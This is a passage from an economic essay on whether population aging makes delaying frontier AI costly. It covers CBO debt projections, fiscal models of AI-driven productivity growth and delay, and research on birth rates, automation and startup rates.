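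In its February outlook, CBO projected that debt would reach 120 percent of GDP in 2036, above the record of 106 percent set in 1946. Its longer-term projection is 175 percent in 2056. The table breaks down the change in the annual deficit, using figures from *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO's Long-Term Outlook* by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), which campaigns for smaller deficits.

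| | Change from 2025 to 2056, percent of GDP |
|---|---|
| Interest | +3.7 |
| Major health programs | +2.1 |
| Social Security | +0.8 |
| Other spending | −1.8 |
| Revenue | +1.6 |
| Deficit | +3.3 (from 5.8 to 9.1) |

Aging adds to the deficit partly through interest, which accounts for more than the whole rise, because the government borrows to cover growing spending on Social Security and the health programs. That spending grows by 2.9 percent of GDP. If it grows in a straight line, the extra spending adds up to about 45 percent of GDP by 2056, or some 60 percent of the rise in debt, before any interest on it. Without that growth, the primary deficit of 2.2 percent of GDP would be a small surplus.

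Only part of this growth is due to aging. According to the Peterson Foundation, spending on Medicare, the public health insurance for people over 65, rises from 3.3 percent of GDP to 5.5 percent, an increase of two thirds. The ratio of old people to working-age people rises by less than a quarter. Most of the increase in Medicare spending must therefore come from higher spending per patient, partly because the patients will be older. If Medicare spending grew only as fast as the ratio, Medicare and Social Security together would grow by about 1.5 percent of GDP instead of 2.9. By this estimate, the growing number of old people directly explains about a third of the rise in debt. Much of the rest comes from an existing gap between taxes and spending.

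CBO's baseline also depends on assumptions about what Congress will do. Auerbach and Gale calculate that debt would reach 211 percent of GDP if Congress made the temporary tax cuts of 2025 permanent and kept public services at their present level.

CBO's baseline already assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the coming decade (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026, *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*). By CBO's rule of thumb, losing that entire gain would add at most about 2.5 percent of GDP to the debt by 2036. Slowing frontier development probably would not eliminate the whole gain, because wider use of existing models may be enough to produce one this small.

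### What faster productivity does to a budget

Most published estimates support a modest version of the claim that AI will improve public finances. Riedl (2026), in *Even an AI-Sparked Economic Miracle Will Not Save the Federal Budget*, rejects the stronger version that Silicon Valley is pitching to Washington, which is that AI will bring in far more tax revenue, make public services cheaper and remove the threat of a debt crisis.

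Dynan and colleagues first assume that AI raises annual growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the output not accounted for by the amount of labor and capital used, by 0.5 percentage points for thirty years. The increase applies to private business outside farming, which is about three quarters of the economy and where CBO expects TFP to grow 1.1 percent a year. GDP ends up 16 percent larger than in the baseline, and debt reaches 136 percent of GDP in 2056 instead of 175 percent.

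Only 2 points of that 39-point improvement come from revenue rising faster than GDP, because GDP grows along with tax revenue. Another 7 points come from old debt shrinking relative to a bigger economy, after subtracting the effect of higher interest rates. The other 30 points come from spending growing more slowly than GDP.

Social Security ties a new retiree's pension to wages, and afterwards raises it only with prices. Faster growth in productivity and wages therefore raises the pensions of future retirees but not current ones. If wages grow 0.5 percentage points faster each year, a person who has been retired for ten years has a pension about 5 percent lower relative to wages than it would otherwise have been. If that person is typical and pensions cost 6 percent of GDP, the government saves 0.3 percent of GDP a year. A country with twice the share of retirees that spends 12 percent saves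 0.6 percent, so under these rules aging makes productivity growth more valuable to the budget. A country that raises every pension in line with wages saves nothing, however old its population is. The saving also depends on growth staying fast. After a single jump in productivity, retirees with higher pensions gradually replace those with lower ones, and the saving disappears.

Faster growth would help less with health care spending. Hospitals have to pay nurses enough to keep them from taking other jobs, so medical costs tend to rise with wages. CBO assumes that Medicare spending per person eventually grows faster than income per person, but it holds that spending fixed for the first decade of its faster-growth scenario, so it probably overstates the early savings.

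Much of the remaining saving depends on Congress letting spending on defense, research, transport and similar programs fall from 6.1 percent of GDP to 4.5 percent. Dynan and colleagues suspect that the improvement is "partly illusory," because Congress has kept such spending roughly stable relative to GDP for decades. A richer public may want better roads, and old people may not accept pensions that keep falling further behind wages.

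Higher interest rates would also offset some of the gain. CBO assumes that rates would rise by about as much as TFP growth does. The gap between interest and growth in the debt equation would then stay almost unchanged, so faster growth would do little to reduce debt through that term. If rates did not rise at all, debt in 2056 would be lower by a further 12 percent of GDP. AI might hold rates down by attracting foreign savings, or push them up by requiring heavy investment in data centers and power plants.

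Finally, AI may move income from wages to profits, which the United States taxes less. Individual income taxes bring in 52 percent of federal revenue and corporate taxes about 6 percent, according to Fortune (2026). In their most extreme case, Dynan and colleagues assume that TFP grows a full percentage point faster, many people lose their jobs permanently, and all the extra income goes to wealthy owners of capital. They assume a tax rate of 15 percent on that income, compared with 25.9 percent on the average income of the richest fifth of households. Debt is then lower than in the baseline by 49 percent of GDP. If the same people received the gain partly as wages, debt would be lower by 94 percent of GDP, and the debt ratio in 2056 would be below today's.

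Other estimates cover a shorter period. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) finds that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could reduce the annual deficit from about 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent by 2036, but that side effects of AI could offset more than half of this reduction. For example, if AI helps old people live longer, the government pays their pensions and medical bills for more years, so a medical breakthrough could make the budget worse even though longer lives are good. Researchers at Yale estimate that with rapid growth of 3.3 percent a year and a falling share of income going to workers, federal revenue in 2030 would be $216 billion higher, which is about a tenth of that year's projected deficit (Axios, *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem*, 2026).

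CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, estimated that the economy would have to grow 5 to 6 percent a year after inflation for debt to stop rising without any change in taxes or benefits, according to Ma (2026), in *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*. The Penn Wharton figure is 3.5 to 4 percent, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said 3 percent is enough. The debt equation helps explain the spread. To hold debt at about 100 percent of GDP with a primary deficit of 2.6 percent of GDP, growth must exceed the interest rate by 2.6 percentage points. Swagel assumed interest of 4 to 5 percent, which requires growth of about 7 percent, or 5 percent after inflation. The government now pays only about 3.3 percent on average, because much of its debt dates from years when rates were lower. At that rate, the required growth is about 4 percent after inflation, but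 it will rise toward Swagel's figure as old bonds come due. Bessent's 3 percent would be enough only if the primary deficit also shrank.

### What a delay would do to the debt

None of these economists estimated the effect of getting the gain later, but their numbers allow a rough calculation. Suppose a slowdown postpones the start of the extra growth, which then continues at the same pace. Each year of faster growth widens the gap in GDP, and a wider gap brings a larger saving, so the effect on debt grows roughly with the square of time:

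debt reduction after t years = debt reduction after 30 years × (t ÷ 30)²

A one-year delay leaves 29 years of extra growth before 2056, which shrinks the debt reduction in Dynan and colleagues' first case from 39 percent of GDP to 36.4 percent. A five-year delay leaves 25 years and shrinks the reduction to 27.1 percent. The table shows the same calculations for their other estimates.

| Effect of AI | Debt in 2056, percent of GDP: no delay | One-year delay | Five-year delay |
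|---|---|---|---|
| TFP growth up 0.5 points, everyone gains | 136 | 139 | 148 |
| TFP growth up 1 point, all gains go to capital | 126 | 129 | 141 |
| TFP growth up 1 point, gains go to the wages and capital of the richest fifth | 81 | 87 | 110 |
| No gain beyond CBO's baseline | 175 | 175 | 175 |

These figures probably overstate the effect of a delay. If the debt reduction built up in a straight line, a one-year delay in the first case would add 1.3 percent of GDP to the debt, and a five-year delay would add 6.5 percent. The calculation also assumes that a slowdown postpones all the extra growth, but firms would keep finding uses for existing models. By the same calculation, Amodei's proposed legal wait, with an estimated delay of 3.5 to 5 months, would add about 1 percent of GDP to the debt by 2056.

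A delay would cost more if AI produced a bigger boom. If AI cut the annual deficit by 4 percent of GDP, as in the most favorable case of Harris and colleagues, each year of delay would mean extra borrowing of up to 4 percent of GDP. Many people in the AI industry expect faster growth than any of these economists assume. If they are right, a delay would be more expensive, but AI would also reduce the debt much faster once it arrived.

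Most of the fiscal cost of delay would arise even in a country with a stable age structure, because faster economic growth would still shrink existing debt relative to GDP and outpace spending. In the United States, Social Security and health spending is expected to rise by 2.9 percent of GDP, and this increase will make up about 14 percent of all non-interest spending in 2056. If the savings from faster economic growth are proportional to non-interest spending, the increase accounts for about 14 percent of the cost of delay. That is about 0.4 percent of GDP for a one-year delay and 1.7 percent for a five-year delay, and part of it reflects more expensive medical care rather than an older population. The demographic part of the cost is therefore small in the United States. It should be larger in Italy, and larger still in South Korea, provided those governments let pensions grow more slowly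 than wages.

### The debt-crisis argument

A government's finances may worsen suddenly, so averages could be misleading. Investors lend at low interest as long as they expect to be repaid. If they begin to doubt it, they demand higher interest, which increases the deficit and the debt, deepening their doubts. Swagel compared this loop to a "turbocharger." A government caught in it has to cut pensions and raise taxes suddenly, or let inflation reduce the real value of its debt, and old people on fixed incomes have little chance to adjust. If a certain level of debt triggers this loop, a delay in AI development that pushes a country just past that level could do far more damage than one would expect from a few points of GDP.

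The danger is more credible than it was a year ago. The interest rate on ten-year US government bonds reached 5.23 percent in late September, the highest since 2007, according to Ma's *Here's how much worse U.S. debt could get as Treasury yields surge* (2026). CBO had expected an average of 4.1 percent for 2026. If rates gradually rise to one percentage point above its baseline, CBO projects that debt will reach 222 percent of GDP in 2056 instead of 175 percent. The economy would also be 3 percent smaller, according to the Senate Budget Committee's *CBO Issues Scary As Hell New Debt Projections That Will Profoundly Impact* (2026). CRFB's *CBO Finds Rising Rates Could Explode the Debt* (2026) puts debt in 2036 at 124 to 133 percent of GDP if rates average 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points above the baseline.

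In normal conditions, though, extra debt raises interest rates only slightly, by 0.015 percentage points for each additional 1 percent of GDP in Swagel's estimate. In the first row of the table, a one-year delay would therefore raise rates by 0.04 points and a five-year delay by 0.18. The effect is large only if there is a threshold of debt that sets off a crisis, and nobody knows where that threshold lies. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 percent of GDP, each extra 1 percent of GDP in debt adds one percentage point to the chance of a crisis by 2056. A one-year delay then adds 2.6 points and a five-year delay adds 12. Twelve points would be a serious increase in risk, but aging would account for less than 2 of them by the rough method above.

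The assumed range is probably too pessimistic for a country that borrows in its own currency. Japan's government has owed more than twice the country's annual output for many years without such a crisis, though it owes much of that to its own central bank. Italy is at greater risk because it cannot issue euros.

Timing weakens the argument further. By the square rule, an extra 0.5 percentage points of TFP growth reduces US debt by only about 4 percent of GDP in the first ten years. CBO's more generous ten-year rule of thumb puts the reduction at about 12 percent of GDP. If investors lost confidence in 2032, growth gains of this size would be too small to prevent it, with or without an AI slowdown. A crisis in the 2050s would leave Congress decades to act. A delay of a year or two would decide the outcome only if the crisis came between those dates, or if AI raised growth several times as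 much as these economists assume.

Building AI may even bring a crisis closer before its benefits arrive. Ma attributes today's high interest rates partly to heavy borrowing by the companies that build data centers, along with expensive oil and government debt. A slowdown that reduced this borrowing might lower rates for a while. But if investors are counting on AI to bring in tax revenue in the 2040s, a ban with no end date might lead them to sell government bonds, though a one-year slowdown would give them little reason to.

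### Closing the gap without AI

Governments can also reduce their debt by raising taxes or cutting spending. Auerbach and Gale calculate that U.S. debt in 2056 would be at its current level of 99 percent of GDP if Congress permanently raised taxes or cut spending by a total of 2.33 percent of GDP starting in 2027. That is about $707 billion a year in today's economy, equivalent to a 27 percent increase in income tax revenue. If Congress waited until 2032, the required change would be 2.82 percent of GDP. Keeping debt below 150 percent of GDP would require a change of 0.77 percent of GDP starting in 2027.

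By the same figures, changes worth 2.33 percent of GDP lower the debt by 76 points, so offsetting the 2.6 points that a one-year delay adds would take about 0.08 percent of GDP, or $24 billion a year. Congress could cover that by raising income tax revenue by about 1 percent. Offsetting a five-year delay would take about $110 billion a year, or a little over 4 percent more income tax revenue. Pension changes could save the same amounts, and later retirement would also bring in more tax from people who keep working.

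Someone who wants AI soon can reply that Congress will not do any of this, and that if politicians will never raise taxes or cut benefits, growth from AI is the only relief available. The record gives this some support. Auerbach and Gale cite research showing that lawmakers responded to rising deficits by reducing them between 1984 and 2003, but not over the next twenty years. However, the same politicians would decide how to use the growth. Dynan and colleagues point out that the median American's income has risen by over 50 percent in half a century, after inflation, and that voters are still unwilling to pay more tax or accept smaller benefits. Congress could easily spend the gains from AI on tax cuts, as it has spent other windfalls.

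Congress cannot put off every decision until AI arrives. CBO expects the fund that pays Social Security's retirement benefits to run out in 2032, according to CRFB's *CBO's February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook*. By law, Social Security could then pay out only what it collects, which would mean an immediate cut in pensions. CBO's projections assume that the government will borrow to pay full benefits. CRFB's *Debt Could Reach 131% of GDP Under an Alternative Scenario* estimates that if Congress instead held Social Security and the other trust funds to their own revenue, debt would level off at about 111 percent of GDP by 2036, 9 points below the baseline. Few members of Congress would vote for cuts that abrupt, and a mix of higher payroll taxes and slower benefit growth would be easier on people who have already retired. Congress's decision about Social Security in 2032 will probably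 affect debt over the following decade more than whether stronger AI arrives that year or the next.

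## What falling birth rates have done to economic growth so far

The dependency arithmetic leaves out any effect of aging on the growth of output per worker. In the OECD area, the falling support ratio takes 0.2 percentage points a year off growth. Aging reduces growth by more than that if an older workforce improves more slowly, and by less, possibly not at all, if a shortage of young workers pushes firms to install better machines. Birth rates have been falling in much of the world since the 1960s, so economists can check which of these has happened, but they disagree about the answer.

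### Studies that find harm

Maestas, Mullen and Powell (2023) studied how aging affected economic growth in US states between 1980 and 2010. Young people leave stagnating states, so a direct comparison would mistake a result of slow growth for its cause. To avoid this, they predicted each state's aging from its earlier age structure and used only the predicted part. They found that when the share of people aged 60 and over rose by 10 percent in a decade, for example from 20 to 22 percent, GDP per person ended the decade about 5 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. That is about half a percentage point of growth a year, although it includes the effect of having fewer people at work. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026) repeated the calculation in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* and got the same result.

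Acemoglu and his co-authors, whose own results point the other way, think this finding is fragile. The effect nearly disappears if the analysis leaves out Maestas and her colleagues' adjustment for the mix of industries each state started with. With the adjustment but without Alaska, Hawaii and Washington, DC, the effect shrinks by about a third and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The first check is not very damaging, because there is a good reason to adjust for industry mix, since a state that depends on steel can age and decline for the same reason. The second is more worrying, because three small places should not determine the result, but the smaller estimate has such a wide margin of error that it is also compatible with the original one.

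According to Smith, Aksoy and colleagues (2019) studied OECD countries from 1970 to 2014 and found that low fertility and slow population growth were associated with slower economic growth. Acemoglu and colleagues object that studies of this kind cover too short a period and don't isolate the effect of births. A baby takes about twenty years to reach the workforce, so 44 years of data leave little time to observe how a smaller generation affects an economy.

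Hayashi (2025) found that the effect of aging depends on how far it has gone. The study covers 52 countries that had completed the shift to long lives and low fertility by 1990. It compares their growth up to 2020 with the ratio of people aged 50 to 79 to people aged 20 to 49. GDP per person grew about 0.36 percentage points a year more slowly where that ratio was 10 percent higher. When Acemoglu and colleagues repeated the analysis for 165 countries, the link was about a third as strong. Smith takes Hayashi's results to mean that falling birth rates help countries with fertility above replacement and hurt countries already below it.

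Acemoglu and colleagues dispute this as well. Hayashi compares growth with how old a country is, but they think it should be compared with how fast the country is aging. When they do this, the harm disappears among the 52 countries, and in the larger group the countries that aged faster grew faster. But the two comparisons test different theories. Hayashi argues that young workers do the research that raises productivity. If so, an old country should grow slowly for as long as it stays old, even if it has stopped aging, so Hayashi's comparison suits that theory better. Acemoglu and colleagues answer that the theory is wrong, because young workers are more likely than older ones to do manual work that machines can take over.

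*Where the prime-age population goes, so goes the economy* (2025) reports that Charles Kenny and George Yang of the Center for Global Development also found a threshold. How fast a country's prime-age population (people aged 15 to 65) grew made no significant difference to economic growth, but countries where it was shrinking grew more slowly than the others, even after allowing for the rate of change. The evidence comes from a small group, because few countries had a shrinking prime-age population before 1995. More than half of all countries will have a shrinking prime-age population by 2060.

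Part of the apparent harm depends on how growth is measured. Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao found that Japan has grown slowly per person but has done well per working-age adult. A standard growth model that uses actual changes in the working-age population reproduces output per working-age adult in most advanced economies. On this evidence, Japanese workers kept getting more productive at a normal pace, and income per person lagged because fewer people were of working age.

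### The finding that low birth rates help

Acemoglu and colleagues published the opposite result in July 2026. They used population and income data for 1950 to 2020 to test whether economies with lower birth rates grew faster once the children born at that time reached working age. They used the crude birth rate, the number of births per 100 people each year, which fell worldwide from 3.78 in 1950 to 1.71 in 2025.

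The paper's main comparison is between the birth rates of 107 countries in 1950 and their growth in GDP per adult aged 20 to 70 from 1970 to 2020. It adjusts for each country's income in 1970 and its numbers of younger and older workers. Prosperity can lower birth rates, which would produce a misleading link, but the paper argues that parents in 1950 could not have foreseen growth after 1970. The time lag does not rule out a third factor, such as good schools or stable government, that reduced births in 1950 and raised growth later.

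A birth rate one percentage point lower in 1950 went with GDP per working-age adult 23 log points higher in 2020. A log point is a difference of 0.01 in the natural logarithm of a quantity. For small differences it is nearly the same as 1 percent, and for larger ones the conversion is

percentage difference = 100 × (e^(log points ÷ 100) − 1)

so 23 log points are about 26 percent. Log points are convenient because they add up exactly. The country with the lower birth rate had about 25 log points fewer working-age adults by 2020, and its total GDP was about 2 log points lower. The difference is the gain of 23 log points per adult.

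That averages 0.46 percentage points of extra growth a year over fifty years. The US birth rate in 1950 was 1.6 percentage points lower than Mexico's. By this estimate, this difference explains about three quarters of the gap between American and Mexican growth since 1970, which is a lot to attribute to birth rates.

The second part of the study covers 722 US commuting zones, areas where most residents also work. It uses wages instead of GDP and holds the mix of age, sex, race and education constant. Zones with a birth rate one percentage point lower in 1940 had wage growth 15 log points higher between 1960 and 2020. The effect is smaller than for countries because a zone with few births in one decade often had more in the next, so its workforce shrank by less than half as much as a country's.

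The timing fits the theory. Birth rates had no visible effect on GDP per adult until the smaller generation reached working age. The gap then widened to 22 log points in twenty years and 29 in forty. NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026) also notes that the effect was similar in size for births in the baby boom and in the baby bust that followed.

### Scarce workers and labor-saving machines

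Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the result to induced innovation. When young workers are scarce, their wages rise, and firms have more reason to buy or develop machines that do the same work with fewer people. Economic historians had already used this idea to explain why American manufacturers mechanized faster than British ones in the nineteenth century, and why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain, where wages were high.

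In their model, the effect on GDP of a small fall in the number of young workers is

percentage change in GDP = −(percentage fall in workers) × (workers' share of income) × (1 − a ÷ b)

Here *a* measures how strongly further automation reduces the value of an extra young worker, and *b* measures how quickly the returns to further automation diminish. Suppose young workers earn 60 percent of national income and their number falls by 10 percent. If technology doesn't respond at all, GDP falls by 6 percent. If *a* is half of *b*, it falls by 3 percent, and if the two are equal, it doesn't change. If *a* is larger than *b*, GDP rises.

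In the model, having fewer workers can lead an economy to produce more. A company that develops a new machine collects only part of the benefit, so there is normally too little automation, and a labor shortage pushes companies closer to the right amount. A shortage has the opposite effect on technology that makes workers more valuable instead of replacing them, because companies have less reason to develop it when there are fewer workers.

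Several kinds of evidence point toward this explanation. Countries with lower birth rates later exported a larger share of high-tech goods, and their capital stocks rose, although the standard growth model predicts a fall. Thirty years after the smaller generation began to work, these countries' total factor productivity was 15 log points higher and their working-age population was about 16 log points smaller. With workers earning 60 percent of income, the smaller workforce alone would have cut GDP by 9.6 log points, which the productivity gain more than offset.

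The link to automation is less certain. Countries with lower birth rates shifted toward patents in computing and communications, but the increase in automation patents, the most direct measure, was statistically significant only in the first decade. Total factor productivity is also a residual, so it would rise if a country did well for any unmeasured reason. The usual alternative explanations are better schooling and more women in paid work. Acemoglu and colleagues reject both because women's employment and years of schooling rose more in countries with *higher* birth rates. This surprising pattern may mean that the 1950 birth rate is partly a proxy for how far a country still had to catch up.

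Studies of particular labor shortages make it more plausible that scarce labor encourages automation. Clemens and colleagues (2018) showed that growers turned to more mechanized methods after the United States stopped admitting Mexican farm workers under the bracero program. Bergeaud and colleagues (2025) found more patents for labor-saving technology in the French regions that lost the most soldiers in the First World War. According to Equitable Growth's *Demographics, robots, and global economic growth*, Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had earlier found no negative link between aging and growth across countries, which they explained by aging economies adopting robots faster.

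### The test with war deaths

A low birth rate makes a population both older and smaller than it would have been, so birth rates alone cannot show which change affects economic growth. Acemoglu and colleagues tried to separate the two effects using deaths in the Second World War. The soldiers who died were mostly young men, so military deaths made the surviving population older. Civilians died at all ages, so their deaths mainly made the population smaller.

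Across 31 countries, military deaths equal to 1 percent of the 1935 population were associated with GDP per person 9.1 log points higher in 1985. Civilian deaths on the same scale were associated with GDP per person 3.6 log points lower, a difference within the margin of error. Taken at face value, the results mean that aging raises incomes and population decline lowers them. Low birth rates would then do more good in the next few decades, while young workers become scarcer relative to old ones, than later, once the age mix has settled and the population keeps falling.

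This test is weak evidence, however. The military effect becomes statistically significant only from 1985, when a soldier who was 25 in 1943 would have been 67. Politics could also produce the same pattern. Poland had very heavy civilian losses followed by four decades of central planning, while West Germany had heavy military losses followed by a market economy and an export boom. With only 31 countries in the sample, a few such cases can determine the result.

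### Do the estimates survive?

Smith's main complaint is that the cross-country effect shrinks as Acemoglu and colleagues adjust for more differences between countries. The table shows the gain, in log points, associated with a birth rate one percentage point lower. The second number in each cell is the 95 percent margin of error.

| Adjusted for | Countries, 1970–2020 | Countries, two 25-year periods | US commuting zones, 1960–2020 |
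|---|---|---|---|
| Starting income and workforce only | 23 ± 22 | 22 ± 10 | 15 ± 8 |
| Also education | 17 ± 22 | 18 ± 10 | 12 ± 6 |
| Also urbanization | 21 ± 22 | 21 ± 10 | 15 ± 8 |
| Also region | 17 ± 24 | 15 ± 12 | 13 ± 6 |
| All of these together | 4 ± 24 | 11 ± 12 | 7 ± 4 |

The last figure for commuting zones also adjusts for the shares of manufacturing and farming. Smith argues that if measured differences explain so much of the effect, unmeasured ones may explain the rest. The quality of a country's institutions is an obvious candidate, and Acemoglu has long argued that institutions determine which countries grow rich.

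Acemoglu and colleagues reply that 107 countries are too few to separate the effect of births from all other factors at once. That is fair, but it also means the country data cannot settle the question. The results for commuting zones are more reliable, but they are sensitive to adjustments. When Acemoglu and colleagues add the industry adjustment that Maestas and her co-authors used, the effect over two 30-year periods falls from 11 log points to 7, and to 3 with all the other adjustments. The industry adjustment, which weakens this evidence that aging helps, also strengthens the evidence that it does harm.

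A second objection is to the claim by Acemoglu and colleagues that low birth rates had no negative impact on total GDP. Smith answers that they merely failed to detect one. The fifty-year estimate is compatible with anything from a loss of about 25 percent to a gain of about 29 percent. If technology had not responded at all, a fall of 25 log points in the number of working-age adults would have cut total GDP by about 15 log points, or 14 percent, which is well inside that range.

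This matters because GDP per worker would rise somewhat even without new technology, since fewer workers would share the same buildings and machines. On the same assumptions, this effect would account for 10 of the 23 log points. Only the result for total GDP can show whether technology made up the rest of the loss. The estimate from two 25-year periods is more precise and supports Acemoglu and colleagues. Total GDP was 13 log points higher, give or take 12, where the birth rate was one point lower. Adjusting for region reduces the gain to 7 log points, give or take 14.

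Central bank forecasters do not count on such a response. The Bundesbank's *The impact of demographic change on labour supply and growth in Germany* (2026) projects weak potential growth in Germany over the next ten years and attributes much of the weakness to the country's shrinking labor supply. Both views can be right if firms need several decades to adapt.

Smith explains the commuting-zone result differently. New York, Boston and San Francisco had low birth rates in 1940 and fast wage growth later, but talented people and high-tech firms also moved to these cities after 1970. Wages there would have risen faster than in Gary, Indiana, whatever the cities' birth rates. Acemoglu and colleagues compare workers with the same level of education, but education is a crude measure of talent. The effect they find is also mostly in large cities, which fits Smith's explanation. The gain falls from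 15 log points to 5 when they count every zone equally instead of giving more weight to populous ones.

Smith also points out that people are customers as well as workers. A firm buys a robot only if it expects to sell what the robot makes, and a smaller population buys less. In the past, a country with few births could sell to a world whose population was growing quickly. If most countries shrink at once, their firms will have no such market.

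### Beyond the range of the data

Fernández-Villaverde, whom Smith quotes, objects that the seven decades of data contain nothing like today's lowest birth rates. China now has 0.63 births a year per 100 people, Japan 0.6 and South Korea 0.46. Acemoglu and colleagues concede the point in their conclusion, writing that aging and population decline will be much faster in the coming decades, particularly in China, and that the economy may adjust differently.

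The past does little to constrain the forecast. Suppose a country's birth rate falls from the world average of 1.71 percent to South Korea's 0.46 percent. If each percentage-point fall raises output per working-age adult by 23 log points, output per working-age adult ends up 33 percent higher. Acemoglu and colleagues also ran a version that uses proportional changes in the birth rate instead of percentage points, and its estimate, which is not statistically significant, implies a gain of 95 percent. Hayashi's results suggest a loss.

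The best reply comes from an appendix to the 2026 paper. Among countries that had already completed the shift to low fertility, a birth rate one point lower was still associated with a gain of 21 log points over 25 years. This is evidence against the association suddenly reversing once fertility becomes low. But the birth rates are from 1950 and 1975, when almost no country had a rate close to South Korea's today.

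Outside experts disagreed about how convincing the historical evidence is and were unsure whether it applies to current trends, according to Germany's Science Media Center, which published their assessments in *Niedrige Geburtenrate hatte keinen Effekt auf das Wirtschaftswachstum* (Prettner, Kuhn and Ludwig, 2026). Klaus Prettner, an economist in Vienna, praised the methods and found it plausible that falling birth rates had not held back growth in the past.

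The evidence as a whole counts against the assumption that low birth rates must make workers less productive, at least at the rates of the late twentieth century. It is too weak to show that low birth rates make countries richer.

### What induced automation means for a slowdown

If scarce labor leads to automation, aging does less harm and an old country needs AI less urgently. How much less depends on the estimated effect of lower birth rates on growth. If a birth rate one percentage point lower adds 0.46 percentage points to annual growth, a birth rate 0.4 points lower would cancel the 0.2-point drag from the support ratio. With all the adjustments in the table, the estimated effect is 0.08 points, and the birth rate would have to be 2.5 points lower, which is more than the world's birth rate has fallen since 1950.

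The same mechanism is also an argument against a long halt, because firms can respond to a shortage of workers only if better machines are available. If technology stood still, the whole loss from having fewer workers would remain. For a country with a birth rate one point lower, that is the 9.6 log points of GDP over thirty years, or about 0.3 percent for each year in which firms can't respond. All of this loss would count toward the demographic part of the cost of delay, since a country with a stable age structure has no shortage to make up for.

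A slowdown in frontier AI would stop much less than that. Firms responded to labor scarcity in the past with industrial robots, computers and farm machinery, which they could keep improving during a slowdown. Acemoglu and colleagues also expect firms to respond mainly by adopting technology, and less by inventing it. Existing AI models would probably spread fastest in the countries with the worst labor shortages. The loss would grow if the halt lasted for decades and firms ran out of uses for the technology they had, especially in care work, where machines have so far replaced few people.

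Smith notes that Acemoglu predicted in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity by less than 0.53 percent over ten years, and warned in 2021 that it might push down wages without making workers more productive. If Acemoglu is right, AI cannot do for aging societies what earlier machines did, and aging is more dangerous than the 2026 paper implies. But delaying AI by a year would then forfeit only about 0.05 percent of output. Aging is therefore a strong reason to develop AI quickly only for someone who expects it to raise productivity far more than Acemoglu does.

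But if Hayashi is right, the economies of countries with older populations have grown more slowly since 1990, despite computers and robots, because these countries lack young people to do research. More of these machines would not solve that problem, so AI would have to come up with the ideas the missing researchers would have had.

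## Aging, innovation and the supply of new ideas

Hayashi's explanation holds only if young people do a large share of the world's research. If they do, an aging country runs short of inventors long before it runs short of people in general, and AI that can invent may be worth more there than in a country with a stable age structure.

### Age and invention

People tend to do their most inventive work in early middle age. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, found that the age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors made their breakthroughs rose by about six years over the twentieth century. Later generations started innovating at an older age, probably because they had more to learn first, and they did not make up for it by achieving more in later life. Patenting peaks in people's forties. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found that the founders of the fastest-growing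 one in a thousand new American firms were 45, on average, when they started them.

On this evidence, a workforce loses little inventiveness when its average age rises from 38 to 43. The loss comes when a small generation reaches its forties. The 230,000 people born in South Korea in 2023, for example, will not turn 45 until 2068.

An older population may also hold back new companies indirectly, even if each person stays as inventive as ever. *Demographic Origins of the Startup Deficit* (Karahan, Pugsley and Şahin, 2019) cites two studies, one by Engbom and one by Liang, Wang and Lazear, which found that people have less incentive to start a business when the workforce is older. It also cites Bornstein, who found that older customers are less likely to want new products.

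Japan, Germany and South Korea are old or aging fast, and they still invest heavily in research. South Korea spends about 5 percent of its GDP on research and development, and Japan and Germany each spend a little over 3 percent, compared with an OECD average of about 2.7 percent. The results of that spending are harder to judge, because an aging country could spend more and discover less. Japan's output per working-age adult has kept growing at a normal pace, but Acemoglu and colleagues found only a brief rise in labor-saving patents in countries with low birth rates.

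Comparisons between countries cannot settle the question, because ideas cross borders. A Japanese factory can use an American invention, so Japan could stop inventing and still get richer as long as other countries kept inventing. The bigger worry is that most of the countries that produce ideas will age and shrink at the same time.

### Fewer new firms

Economists have better evidence on a related effect: when the number of workers grows more slowly, people start fewer companies. In 1979, 13 percent of American employers were new firms. By 2007, only about 10 percent were. Karahan and colleagues explain much of this decline with a simple relationship:

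startup rate = (labor force growth + closure rate) ÷ (1 + labor force growth)

New firms have to replace the ones that close and employ the workers added as the labor force grows. Existing firms would hire those workers only if wages fell, and in the model new firms enter before that happens. Suppose 9 percent of firms close each year. The startup rate is then 10.8 percent if the labor force grows by 2 percent a year, 9.9 percent if it grows by 1 percent, and 8.1 percent if it shrinks by 1 percent. Young firms are the most likely to fail, so fewer startups lead to fewer closures, and fewer new firms are then needed as replacements. With this feedback, a fall of one percentage point in labor force growth eventually lowers the startup rate by 1.3 points.

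Data from US states give a similar figure, 1.19 points. Like Maestas and her co-authors, Karahan and colleagues used only the change they could predict, here from birth rates twenty years earlier and, in a separate test, from old migration patterns. They also found that firms of a given age survive and grow about as well as they used to. This counts against the idea that starting a company has become much more expensive, because a large rise in costs would also have changed which firms survive.

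Karahan, Pugsley and Şahin (2024) attribute about half of the decline to slower growth in the labor supply. That slowdown was only partly demographic. The US labor force grew quickly in the 1970s partly because more women were taking paid jobs, and that increase would have ended even in a country with a young population. In an earlier draft, they used only the growth of the working-age population and could explain about a third of the decline.

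With fewer startups, the average firm gets older. In *From Population Growth to Firm Demographics*, Hopenhayn, Neira and Singhania (2022) attribute two other American trends to this aging. Large firms employ a growing share of workers, and workers receive a smaller share of national income. Older firms also improve their productivity more slowly, according to work by Alon and colleagues cited by Karahan and colleagues.

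In *Population Growth and Firm Dynamics*, Peters and Walsh (2021) estimated that the slowdown in US population growth since the 1980s, and its expected continuation, raises economic growth for about two decades and then lowers it. If so, the period of higher growth has already ended. In their model, the number of products must grow in line with the population in the long run, because otherwise the profit on each product would either vanish or grow without limit. Slower population growth therefore means fewer new products and less pressure on established firms. The published version (Peters and Walsh 2026) also concludes that slower population growth reduces the entry of new firms and lowers economic growth.

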